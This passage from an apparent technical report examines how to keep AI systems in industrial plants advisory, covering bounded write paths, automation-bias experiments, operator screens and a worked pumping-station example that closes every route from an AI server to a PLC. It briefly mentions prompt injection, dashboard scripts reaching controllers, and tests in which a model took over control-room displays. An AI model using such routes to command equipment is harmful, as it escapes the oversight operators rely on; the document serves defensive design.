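| Cumulative change of 3 °C and 20 percentage points | Prevents it, as the air leaves at no more than 38 °C |
| Rule that *T* + 12/*f* must stay below 42 | Prevents it if the servers produce the expected heat |
| Return to ordinary control when the outgoing air reaches 40 °C | Responds to the actual temperature, if the sensor works |
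| Thermostat wired to start full cooling | Responds even if the control software fails |

The cumulative limit works only if the AI can't reset it. If the count restarts every midnight from the current settings, the AI can reach 24 °C and 60% on the second day. The owner should measure the change from a fixed starting point or require a person to approve a new starting point. Letting the AI change only one setpoint, as Joo and Kim did in each run, also prevents this combination.

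A sequence of commands can also do harm even if it ends where it began, like the target level that moves up and down all day and wears out the waterworks' pump. A limit on net change would not prevent this, because each change reverses the last. To prevent similar wear, Luo and colleagues allowed each chiller to turn on and off at most once every two hours.

### When the savings justify the path

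Luo and colleagues note that space cooling uses around 10% of the world's electricity, so a 10% saving on all of it would cut total use by 1%. If people have to enter every setting by hand, they may lose much of that benefit. For an individual owner, let *G* be the extra money that direct control saves each year compared with advice, *L* the cost of a serious accident and *p* the added yearly probability of one. On money alone, the write path is worthwhile only if

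*p* < *G*/*L*.

If a cooling plant uses one megawatt on average, direct control saves 10% more than advice, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, then *G* is $87,600 a year. The last column of the table again uses the approximation 3 divided by the number of trials, counting each accident-free year as one trial.

| Cost of a serious accident | Highest acceptable added risk | Accident-free plant-years needed to show it |
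|---|---|---|
| $1 million | One accident in 11 years | About 34 |
| $1 billion | One accident in 11,400 years | About 34,000 |

A company with many similar data centres could gather 34 plant-years of experience fairly quickly, but no one could gather 34,000 for a particular kind of chemical works. The trials by Luo and colleagues provide about a quarter of a plant-year, since the AI had control on alternate days for three months at each of two sites. The calculation also leaves out deaths, which many owners would refuse to price, and intruders, who may attack more often once they learn a write path exists.

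A bounded write path is therefore defensible for data centre cooling, ventilation and similar processes if temperatures change slowly, full cooling is a safe fallback and the worst likely outcome is damaged equipment or an interrupted service. Independent protection against overheating should still be in place. The case is weaker where a wrong setting could injure people before anyone can respond, or where no single fallback is always safe. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes agents built to operate equipment through a software model of the plant, and concludes that safety-critical conditions still require human intervention. Giving an AI control of a safety system that shuts down a dangerous process would save hardly any energy, so little is lost by removing the write path.

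The number of decisions also matters. An operator can check and enter a daily pumping schedule in a few minutes, so the waterworks would gain little by letting an AI enter it directly. Cooling with 288 decisions a day is much harder to run on advice alone, but engineers can still study the AI's advice and add its best ideas to the ordinary controls. Luo and colleagues found that their AI saved energy by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers had less work to do, whereas the ordinary controls kept the relevant temperature setpoint fixed. An engineer could write a rule that varies this setpoint with the weather, test it and load it into the building's controls. The plant would keep part of the saving without accepting any commands from the AI.

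## The operator's screen as the remaining path

Even if a plant accepts no commands from an AI system, its staff usually read the system's output and may act on it. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners describe a read-only predictive maintenance system and say the dashboards that track the AI's performance should ideally be part of the existing operator screens. They don't expressly ask for the AI's recommendations, such as when to take equipment out of service, to appear there, but an owner who has put the dashboards on those screens will probably add them.

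Showing the AI's output on the operator's screen is sensible, because operators then have only one place to look. But that screen has to be able to command the plant, so the software that displays the output might also pass a command to a controller. And wherever the output appears, an operator may send a harmful command because the AI recommended it.

### From the display to the controller

Suppose the waterworks' operator screen can show web pages, and an engineer adds a panel showing the AI supplier's dashboard. The dashboard page may contain a script, a small program that runs when the page opens. If the screen software lets the script use the operator's login, the script can change the setpoint just as the screen's own button does. The AI still has read-only access to plant data, but it also has a write path through the page and the screen software. An intruder who took over the supplier's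 web server could use the same path.

Well-designed screen software keeps such a page away from the operator's login, but this is an access policy and depends on the software having no flaws. The owner can restrict this route further by letting in only numbers and fixed codes, such as a pump's number and the days until its next repair, and having the operator screen draw the panel itself.

A button marked "Apply" needs a person's click, so it isn't strictly a write path. But if the supplier's page controls both the label and the value behind it, the label can read 3.2 metres while the click sends 4.5, and the operator approves a value that never appeared on the screen. Intruders may also attack the screen software directly. In the Booz Allen tests, a model altered the operator interface and took over the control room's displays, according to Help Net Security.

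A data diode makes it harder to put AI output on an operator screen. If the AI runs outside the diode, its results can't reach a screen on the control network unless the owner adds an inward link, which would make the restriction depend on software again. Running the AI inside the diode avoids that link but puts the AI on the same side as the controllers. CISA recommends both one-way transfers out of the plant and dashboards within operator screens but doesn't explain how to combine them.

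The simplest solution is for the waterworks to display the recommendations on a second computer on the operator's desk, connected only to the network outside the diode. Nobody can send a command from it to the PLC, whatever software it runs, because no cable leads there. To follow a recommendation, the operator has to turn to the other screen and enter the change themselves. This protection is architectural as long as nobody connects the two machines or carries files between them.

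The disadvantage is that the operator has another screen to watch. *NuHF Claw* (2026) reports that highly integrated digital displays in nuclear control rooms have brought new kinds of error, including operators confusing which mode a system is in and getting lost among screens. Adding an AI panel to the existing displays would make them more complex, while a separate machine would divide the operator's attention. A small plant with one pump could manage either easily, but a large control room should test both layouts with its own staff.

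### How often people follow wrong advice

Running the AI on a separate machine does not protect operators from bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) traces the idea to work by Mosier and Skitka in 1996. This bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by stopping a healthy pump. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it, for example by leaving a failing pump in service.

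In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested commission errors in a task much like a plant operator's. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system whose valves could leak or stick and whose sensors could fail. When an alarm sounded, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. They could open any reading they needed with a mouse click.

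One group of 14 students worked without help. Three other groups of 14 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. The aid gave one group only the diagnosis, gave another the diagnosis and a list of the necessary actions, and for the last also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. Manzey and colleagues told all three groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

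During the experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake, but those who followed it spent less time on each reading than those who rejected it.

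The aid was still useful overall. Students with an aid ordered the right repair almost every time its diagnosis was correct, while unaided students did so about 91% of the time over the same period. If a share *e* of diagnoses are wrong and 43% of users follow a wrong one, people with the aid are right in about 1 − 0.43*e* of cases. This exceeds 91% as long as *e* is below about 21%. The calculation assumes that people would trust the aid just as much if it failed more often, which is unlikely, and it treats every error as equally serious. An owner with a fairly accurate system might therefore see fewer mistakes in total but more that come from following the system's wrong diagnoses.

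Reichenbach and colleagues examined why people overlook a contradiction in front of them. They tested 88 engineering students on a similar task and questioned them immediately after the aid's last, wrong diagnosis. Eleven had followed it, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.

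### Newer studies and expert users

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support in a realistic control room. The study recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group had AI support that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and gave steps for recovery. A comparison group had the same alarm system and on-screen procedures but no AI.

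In two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster. In the hardest scenario, in which the reactor could overheat and many alarms came at once, the only significant difference was that this group acknowledged more alarms. This is good evidence that advice can help with ordinary faults, but the comparison did not measure the harm from wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested wrong AI advice outside process control. The AI was wrong in a quarter of trials, and participants overrode its wrong advice 43.8% of the time in one condition and 35.4% in another. About two-thirds of all their overrides rejected correct advice. A plant therefore can't take frequent overrides as a sign of careful checking, since operators may be rejecting correct advice.

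Professional experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment, a far higher error rate than most plants would accept.

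Some evidence also suggests that these experiments exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. In the other nine, the bias was much weaker when experts performed a task from their real jobs. Many of the rest used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

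*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on easy identification tasks where the AI was wrong. After adjusting for factors such as age and practice performance, the West Point group's odds of following the wrong advice were about 60% lower.

Plant operators know their equipment and have a strong interest in getting decisions right, so they may do better than students using an unfamiliar simulator. But they work long shifts in which the advice is nearly always good. None of these experiments tested experienced plant operators on wrong advice from a current AI model, so an owner shouldn't rely on any single error rate.

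### Two hundred recommendations a month

A simple calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Let *N* be the number of recommendations a month, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that operators catch. The expected number of wrong actions is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an AI system makes 200 recommendations a month and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. If operators catch 75% of the wrong ones, one wrong action follows each month. If habit lowers that share to 50%, two follow. The table also shows the result if operators caught wrong advice as often as people did in some of the experiments.

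| Source of the catch rate | Wrong advice caught | Wrong actions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Careful operators (assumed) | 75% | 1 |
| Operators who check less from habit (assumed) | 50% | 2 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first failure of the aid | 57% | 1.7 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, first failure | 80% | 0.8 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, after an earlier failure | 95% | 0.2 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, two conditions | 35% to 44% | 2.2 to 2.6 |

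The fall from 75% to 50% is only an assumption. Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether a longer run of good advice makes people less careful, by giving students either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 6 of 22 students who had seen five correct ones and 3 of 22 who had seen 20, and the difference was not significant. The experiment lasted a few hours, though, and can't show what happens after a year in which operators rarely see a mistake.

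If habit does have this effect, a more accurate AI might not reduce the harm. Halving the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 1% would cut them from four a month to two. But if operators relax and catch 50% of them instead of 75%, they would still carry out one a month, as before. They would, however, spend less time on false alarms.

Time also limits how carefully recommendations can be checked. Checking each one for 15 minutes would take 50 hours a month, more than a full working week. At one minute each, it would take a little over three hours, but a minute is hardly enough to compare several readings. An owner could get better checks by having the AI send only the 50 most important recommendations.

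The calculation leaves out omission errors, because a failure the AI never mentions isn't among the 200 recommendations. It also treats all wrong advice as accidental. An intruder using prompt injection or a false sensor reading would choose advice that looked sensible, and operators would probably catch less of it.

Most wrong maintenance advice does limited damage. CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk listed in that assessment is replacing equipment too early, which wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone. It would be worse if the waterworks stopped its only working pump for a repair while the tank was low.

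### What the operator still adds

Even an operator who follows too much of an AI system's advice limits how quickly that advice reaches the equipment. An AI with a write path could carry out 200 recommendations within seconds, while an operator who takes ten minutes to read, enter and confirm each one completes six in an hour. If a fault in the AI makes all its advice wrong, staff can see the effects of the first few changes and stop. The delay is a drawback when an equipment fault develops quickly, but a worn bearing can usually wait an hour.

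An operator can take fewer actions than a program on the control network can. Operators can use only the on-screen controls their role permits, and they send one command at a time. If only engineers can load PLC programs, an AI's advice to an operator to rewrite one would have no immediate effect.

Operators know things that aren't in the data. Suppose the AI correctly finds that the bearing on pump 1 is worn and recommends stopping the pump today. The operator may know that pump 2 is in pieces on the workshop floor and that a hot weekend is coming, so stopping pump 1 would leave the town without water.

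In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose judging such advice by the action it recommends, separately from the diagnosis. They check whether the evidence supports the action, whether the AI has the authority to propose it, whether the action follows the plant's procedures and whether its physical consequences would be acceptable. A recommendation that fails any check is ineligible, even if the diagnosis is excellent. Advice to wait, verify a reading or call someone more senior can pass when the evidence is poor.

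The method gives the AI an advisory role in which it may explain, prioritize and recommend checks, but not instruct operators to make a direct change to the plant. A waterworks could use the same rule to keep the instruction "lower the alarm limit" off the operator's screen. Misra and colleagues have built test profiles for only two processes, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and acknowledge that they haven't yet shown how the method would work with real operators.

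### Which display measures have evidence behind them

Removing every clickable command from the AI's display closes the route from a click to the controller. There is less evidence that it makes people think harder. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the group that could carry out the whole repair by confirming once followed the wrong diagnosis in 5 of 14 cases. This was slightly less often than the other groups, but the difference was not significant. That group did skip more of the necessary checks on the most complex faults. With only 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Entering values by hand also allows typing errors, so the controller still needs a range check.

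The display should make rejecting advice as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed annotations they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra effort. A plant that requires a written explanation for every rejection but none for an approval gives busy operators a reason to approve.

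Showing raw readings beside each recommendation lets operators check it. At the waterworks, the display could show the bearing's vibration over the past month, the pump's speed and the normal range next to the advice to stop the pump. This takes little effort, and without the readings nobody in the control room could check the advice. But in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 18 students who were misled had been misled even though they had already opened the relevant readings.

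Explanations may not help much either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid that recommended manoeuvres sometimes chose the worse one. People followed the wrong advice in 60.6% of cases with a transparent version and 51.3% with the ordinary version, a difference that was not significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise found that richer interfaces didn't help people distinguish right advice from wrong. An owner could instead show the operator the readings and ask for a judgement before revealing the AI's recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes prompting people to reflect in this way as an attempt to reduce overreliance.

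An independent instrument can catch sensor faults that a display cannot reveal. If the vibration sensor on pump 1 has come loose, it may report 9 millimetres per second when the true value is 3. The AI recommends stopping the pump, and the raw reading beside the recommendation seems to support it because both depend on the same sensor. A technician with a handheld meter would find the mistake. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output with alternative sensors, including their own senses. To save time, the waterworks could require this check only before taking a pump out of service. If that applied to 40 of the 200 recommendations, checks of 15 minutes each would take ten hours a month.

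Experience of wrong advice has some of the best experimental support. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, 9 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid had never failed them before, compared with 2 of 44 who had already seen it fail once. The type of failure seems to matter. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience alarms that failed to sound. They later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors. A waterworks should therefore include both wrong recommendations and missing alarms in its drills.

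CISA also suggests sending the recommendations of passive AI systems through the plant's existing change management process, in which staff document, review and approve a change before anyone makes it. A recommendation to stop pump 1 would become a work request, and a maintenance planner would see that pump 2 was already out of service. This suits predictive maintenance well because few of its decisions are urgent.

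A second signature is less valuable if the second person reads the same screen. *Check the box!* summarizes flight-simulator research in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. People showed less bias when held responsible for the accuracy of their decisions, and performed better after learning about the bias and being encouraged to verify the system. But 43% of Manzey and colleagues' participants followed the wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning. The second person should therefore use different evidence, such as the handheld reading or the maintenance schedule.

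### Human approval as a policy

A fair objection is that human approval is itself a policy. An operator may stop checking recommendations, just as an administrator may leave a write switch on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* adds that overreliance can arise even when a person keeps formal authority. If an operator approves every recommendation within two seconds, the AI has almost as much control over the equipment as it would with a direct write path.

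Whether the design ensures that a person acts depends partly on how approval works. If software holds the AI's command until the operator clicks "Approve", a changed setting could remove the person from the process. If the AI's output appears only on a separate machine, the operator has to enter the command on another computer, and no setting can remove that step. The connection still can't guarantee that the operator has checked the advice, so checking remains a matter of policy.

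Operators' checking of the AI's recommendations, unlike the absence of a cable, varies from month to month, so the owner has to measure it. One way is to tell operators that known wrong recommendations will be mixed in with the real ones, then count how many they catch. A supervisor stops any work resulting from the planted recommendations before it begins. If operators caught seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 35% to 93%. If they caught 70 out of 100 over a year, the margin would narrow to about nine percentage points either way.

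If the rate is too low, the owner can reduce the number of recommendations or reserve individual approval for those that could do serious harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. For predictive maintenance, operators could let routine lubrication advice go straight into the work schedule, but check with an independent instrument before they stop a pump. Someone would then need to check that no program turns the schedule's entries into commands.

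## A worked example: tracing every path at a pumping station

Somebody has to trace where the entries in a maintenance schedule go to be sure that no program turns them into commands. The same applies to everything else an AI system produces.

This example uses an invented pumping station with ordinary equipment. It has a level sensor, a PLC, an operator screen, a historian and a pump drive, which runs the motor and sets its speed. The station fills the four-metre tank from the earlier examples. In the utility's office next door, a server runs an AI model that forecasts water demand and bearing wear, produces a dashboard and sends repair requests to a maintenance system. An engineer uses the same laptop in the station and the office.

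### Zones, conduits and a list of connections

In the IEC 62443 standards, a zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs. In part 3-2, ISA (2020) defines a channel as a specific logical or physical link between pieces of equipment. A conduit is a group of channels that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. The owner sets a target security level for each zone and conduit after assessing its risk. In this example, the station's equipment forms a control zone, and the AI server, dashboard and maintenance system form an office zone.

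Cisco's *IoT Security Lab* describes conduits as physical, electronic or process-based, so a laptop that an engineer carries between zones can count as one.

The definition of a conduit doesn't include direction, the property that matters most for an AI that should only watch. The security levels don't specify direction either. According to Trend Micro's *Compliance & Risks*, level 2 requires physical network segmentation, level 3 adds independence from other networks, and level 4 adds the isolation of critical networks. But a firewall can join two physically separate networks and pass commands between them. The utility therefore has to list every connection and note which way a change could travel through it.

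| Connection | Everyday purpose | Direction a change can travel | On the network diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor and PLC | Current that represents the water level | Sensor to PLC | Yes |
| PLC and pump drive | Start, stop and speed commands | Both ways | Yes |
| Operator screen and PLC | Display and control | Both ways | Yes |
| PLC and historian | PLC stores readings and fetches a pump schedule | Both ways | Yes, as "data" |
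| AI server and PLC | AI requests the water level every ten seconds | Both ways | Yes, as "monitoring" |
| AI server and historian | AI reads old measurements and updates the pump schedule | Both ways | Yes, as "data" |
| AI server and dashboard | Recommendations | AI to dashboard | No |
| Dashboard and operator screen | Staff open the dashboard on the operator machine | Dashboard to operator machine | Only the cable |
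| AI server and maintenance system | Repair requests | AI to maintenance system | Yes |
| AI server and drive manufacturer's service | Forecasts of wear | AI to service | Only as "internet" |
| Manufacturer's service and pump drive | Remote support through a mobile router | Both ways | No |
| Laptop and AI server | Model updates | Both ways | No |
| Laptop and PLC | New programs, through a separate port | Both ways | No |

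The diagram's omissions are understandable. It shows the cables that the utility's own staff installed, but the manufacturer fitted the router inside the drive's cabinet, and the laptop is in a drawer most of the year. The NCSC gives a similar example, an unsecured radio link that appears on no diagram but is still part of the network's edge.

### What the AI can reach

Engineers using cyber-informed engineering, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, start with the physical damage that a digital failure or attack could do, then look for design changes that prevent or limit it. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents the method as a complement to existing security standards, so the utility can use it alongside zones and conduits.

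*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) breaks the work into four steps. The engineers define what the system is for, list its data points and the order in which it uses them, work out what would happen if somebody manipulated each step in that order, and look for ways to prevent the worst results. At the pumping station, the purpose is to keep enough water in the tank. The data points include the measured level, the target level, the alarm limits, the start command and the drive's speed settings.

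*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) distinguishes three ways to interfere with a control loop: altering its inputs, rewriting its algorithm or changing its output. These categories are useful for checking the list above for omissions. A false target level is an altered input. The algorithm is the PLC's program, which the list omits. The drive's speed settings affect the output because they determine how the motor responds to a correct command from the PLC.

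The trace itself is mechanical. Let *R*₀ contain only the AI server. At each round,

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*v* : a change can travel directly from some *u* in *R*ₖ to *v*},

and the trace ends when a round adds nothing. The first round adds the PLC, historian, dashboard, maintenance system, manufacturer's service and laptop. The second adds the pump drive and the operator screen. The third adds nothing. The AI's output can therefore reach everything except the level sensor, which only sends out a current.

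A change can travel along any of these routes without a person approving it. The engineer has to carry the laptop but doesn't have to read every file on it, so the trace treats the laptop as a cable that somebody plugs in now and then.

### Closing five crossings

The AI's output can enter the control zone in five places. The utility closes them one at a time and repeats the trace after each change.

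The polling connection is the most obvious path, since the cable that carries the AI server's requests could also carry writes. A firewall that discards the writes would still be only an access policy. If the messages are encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt them first, and the NCSC warns that an intruder who took over such a device could read or alter them. The utility unplugs the cable instead. The AI loses very little, because the PLC already sends the same readings to the historian.

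The pump schedule, like the similar one at the waterworks, is harder to spot. Every evening, the AI writes 24 hourly target levels into a table on the historian, and the PLC fetches them at midnight. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*, a training exercise about a fictional water utility, Wright and Lampe (2024) ask where connected systems might activate command logic in the system being designed. Someone asking that question would find the table, which a search for incoming commands would miss.

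To close this crossing, the utility replaces the historian's office connection with a unidirectional gateway, and the AI reads a replica of the historian in the office. An engineer also deletes the instruction that makes the PLC read the table, in case another program ever writes to it. Operators now enter the targets by hand. They cut the schedule to two values, one for the day and one for the night, when electricity is cheaper. This loses a little of the saving, but the values take less than a minute to enter.

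The new gateway doesn't yet protect the station, because the next path goes around it. The operator machine has a second cable, to the office network, so that staff can open the AI's dashboard beside the pump controls. A script on the dashboard page could use the operator's login, and an intruder on the AI server could attack the operator machine through the cable. The utility unplugs the cable and puts a separate office computer on the operator's desk.

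The AI server can affect the drive through the manufacturer's service, because it sends the service forecasts of bearing wear and the service automatically adjusts the drive's speed settings to suit. Cutting either connection would break this route. Turning off the forecasts would be easy, but somebody could turn them on again from a keyboard, and the router would remain open to other intruders. Wastewater Digest's *Cybersecurity for collection systems* describes a 2023 case in Pennsylvania in which attackers took over an internet-exposed PLC with default passwords at a booster station, and operators had to run the station manually.

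The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) includes two more recent attacks, both in 2025, that were apparently tied to internet-exposed automation. In one, attackers misoperated a Norwegian dam for hours. The other briefly stopped a small Polish hydropower plant. Ginter's employer sells unidirectional gateways, but the lesson about exposed equipment applies whether or not a site buys one.

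The utility removes the router and accepts that some repairs will take longer. The manufacturer's engineers can still see a problem if the gateway also sends out a copy of the operator screen. Owl Cyber Defense, a diode manufacturer, says its equipment did this for a water and wastewater customer. If some repairs have to be remote, operators could connect the router only for those jobs, perhaps with a switch like the network disconnect in Lampe and colleagues' example of a small power grid. The utility should stop the forecasts while the router is connected, because the connection restores the AI's write path.

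The remaining path is the laptop, which the engineer connects to the AI server to install a new model and, perhaps a week later, to the PLC to load a program. It could carry a harmful file from the server to the PLC. The NCSC uses a malware-infected laptop as its example of how contamination enters a production network. The utility buys a second laptop for PLC work only, removes its wireless card and keeps it locked in the station.

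| Change | Crossings left | What the AI can still alter without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Target level, alarm limits, PLC program, drive settings |
| Unplug the polling cable | 4 | The same |
| Fit the gateway and remove the schedule table | 3 | The same |
| Move the dashboard to a separate computer | 2 | The same |
| Remove the mobile router | 1 | The same |
| Keep a separate laptop for the PLC | 0 | Nothing in the control zone |

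The last column doesn't change until the final row because whoever controls the laptop can change the PLC's program, and the program can change everything else. The first four changes are still worthwhile because they reduce a route that is always open to one that opens a few times a year. But a utility that stopped there might wrongly assume it had removed four-fifths of the problem. Replacing the laptop first would have protected the PLC's program from the AI immediately, since none of the other crossings leads to the programming port.

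The laptop rule is also the weakest of the five measures. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, borrow a ranking from workplace safety. Eliminating the hazard is most effective, followed by substituting something less dangerous, then adding an engineered control, and last, writing a rule. Removing the router eliminates a crossing, and the gateway substitutes a one-way link for a two-way one. The laptop rule still depends on an engineer picking up the right laptop and never copying files between the two. A locked cabinet and a missing wireless card make mistakes less likely, but don't rule them out.

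AI may also enter through the PLC laptop. In Food Engineering, Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions expects AI to affect automation first through tools that help engineers configure systems, because the systems themselves are largely disconnected from the internet. If the engineer uses such a tool to write a PLC program, its output can reach the pump without any network connection. Unless the engineer reads and tests the program before loading it, they do little more than pass the tool's output along.

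The design deliberately keeps two paths that go through people. The operator reads the dashboard and may change the target level, and a technician reads the repair requests and may stop the pump. The utility also checks that only people read the maintenance system's entries. If the PLC switched to another pump when it read an "out of service" entry, the AI would have a sixth crossing.

### Model updates that never enter the plant

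An AI model needs more updates than a pump controller. Suppose the supplier releases a new model every month and a security update for its software every week. If the AI server were in the control zone, 64 files a year would have to enter the plant, each through an inward connection or on a technician's storage device. Any of them could carry malware or introduce a fault.

With the server on the receiving side of the gateway, all 64 go to the office. The supplier can retrain the model, or the utility can replace it with a competitor's, without sending anything to the station. The replica has already been collecting the training data outside the station. Any new target level appears in the outgoing measurements, so the model also gets data on whether operators followed its advice. A malicious update could still make the AI give bad advice, but it couldn't enable the AI to send commands to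 the equipment.

The PLC and historian need their own updates, as they did before the utility bought any AI. Wright and Lampe suggest asking how the supplier delivers these patches, whether the owner can reject one, and whether the supplier ever gives its contractors access. A utility should ask the AI supplier the same questions, although a bad answer is less dangerous when the update stays in the office.

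### When the model has to be in the controller

A supplier may say that its model has to run inside the PLC because a remote one would respond too slowly. For a water level, this is easy to check. If the pump delivers *Q* cubic metres a second into a tank with a floor area of *A* square metres, then during a delay of *τ* seconds the level rises by at most

Δ*h* = *Qτ*/*A*.

With *Q* = 0.02, *A* = 50 and *τ* = 5, the level rises by two millimetres, so speed is no reason to move the model. But a pressure surge travels through a water pipe at roughly 1,000 metres a second and can reach the end of a 500-metre pipe and return in one second, so protection against surges has to be local, though it doesn't have to use AI.

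Some equipment comes with a model built in, such as a drive that adjusts its own speed. Switching the feature off only partly solves the problem because, as Wright and Lampe warn, an attacker who gets in can still use features that ordinary users can't reach. They recommend removing unnecessary features completely or, failing that, raising an alarm when somebody uses one.

The utility could also buy simpler equipment. In the workbook, the fictional utility noticed that its pump only switched on and off, even with a variable-speed drive. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, Lampe and Wright (2024) have the design team choose a relay instead of a networked drive. The controller sends the relay a 24-volt signal that means run or don't run, and an intruder on the network has no drive to reconfigure. A relay wouldn't suit a station that needs different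 pump speeds, and it doesn't protect the controller that sends the signal.

If a model must control the pump from inside, the utility has accepted a write path and should limit the damage with devices the model can't change. Lampe and Wright consider a scenario in which an attacker causes an 18-month outage by switching pumps on and off quickly until they break. They want a control that is governed by physics, has no network connection and is visible to staff, such as a timer relay. At the pumping station, the relay could keep the pump off for ten minutes after every stop. A faulty model that requested a start every ten seconds would get at most six starts an hour instead of 360. If the town drew 10 litres a second, the water level would fall by only 12 centimetres during each pause.

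Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) include a wired pressure switch downstream of each pump. Such devices must be set so they don't interfere with normal operation. In a battery example, Lampe and colleagues set an independent thermostat 10 degrees above the software's limit, so that it acts only if the software fails. They also have maintenance staff check the thermostat every season.

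An embedded model also makes inbound updates necessary again. A technician should try each new version on a test controller before loading it on site. Wright and Lampe recommend keeping a "gold disk", a trusted copy of the software and settings. This copy would let the technician restore the old version if the new one caused problems.

### The acceptance test

Before relying on the new arrangement, the utility should test it on a spare PLC of the same model, with the same settings and network position as the real one but no pump attached.

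1. An engineer connects a laptop to the plant network and writes the value 1 to an unused register on the test PLC. This should succeed.
2. The engineer attempts the same write from the AI server. This should fail, and the engineer confirms at the PLC that the register hasn't changed.
3. The engineer has the AI server put harmless but recognizable values wherever its output goes, such as a recommended target of 3.01 metres, then looks for them on the plant side over the following days.
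4. Somebody who didn't install the system follows every cable, opens every cabinet and lists every port and radio.
5. The engineer updates the table of connections and repeats the trace.

The first step guards against a misleading result. If the engineer had the wrong register address, or the test PLC were switched off, the write from the AI server would fail even with the old polling cable in place. Checking the register detects writes that succeed without a reply. If a route carried messages into the plant but no replies out, the AI server would report a failure although the PLC had stored the new value.

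Even a well-run write test covers only one route at one time. It would miss the old schedule table, because the PLC read the table only at midnight. It would also miss the laptop in its drawer and a router that the manufacturer switched on every other Tuesday. The recognizable values in the third step can reveal some of these delayed routes if the engineer waits long enough.

Although a successful write proves that a path exists, a failed one can't rule out a path, because the test tries only one combination of settings. If ten settings along a route can each be on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The write may have failed only because of a firewall rule that an administrator will change next month. To prove that no path exists, the utility needs the hardware inspection. If no cable, radio or carried device leads inward, the write will fail under all 1,024 combinations.

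The inspection has weak points. Nobody can see inside a sealed gateway, so the utility has to rely on the manufacturer's drawings or an independent laboratory. Equipment may also contain an unused radio. Lampe and colleagues want owners to catalogue every component that could join a network, even if its connection is unused or physically disabled, because a later repair or update might enable it.

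The result is valid only until something changes. Wright and Lampe advise verifying more than once any control that could change or erode. For the pumping station, that means repeating the test after a new device, a firmware update, a new support contract or an emergency in which somebody ran a temporary cable. The NCSC recommends continuously monitoring data flows within and between network segments. Between tests, an alarm for any message that reaches the plant network from outside would reveal a new connection as soon as somebody used it, but an unused one would go unnoticed until the next inspection.
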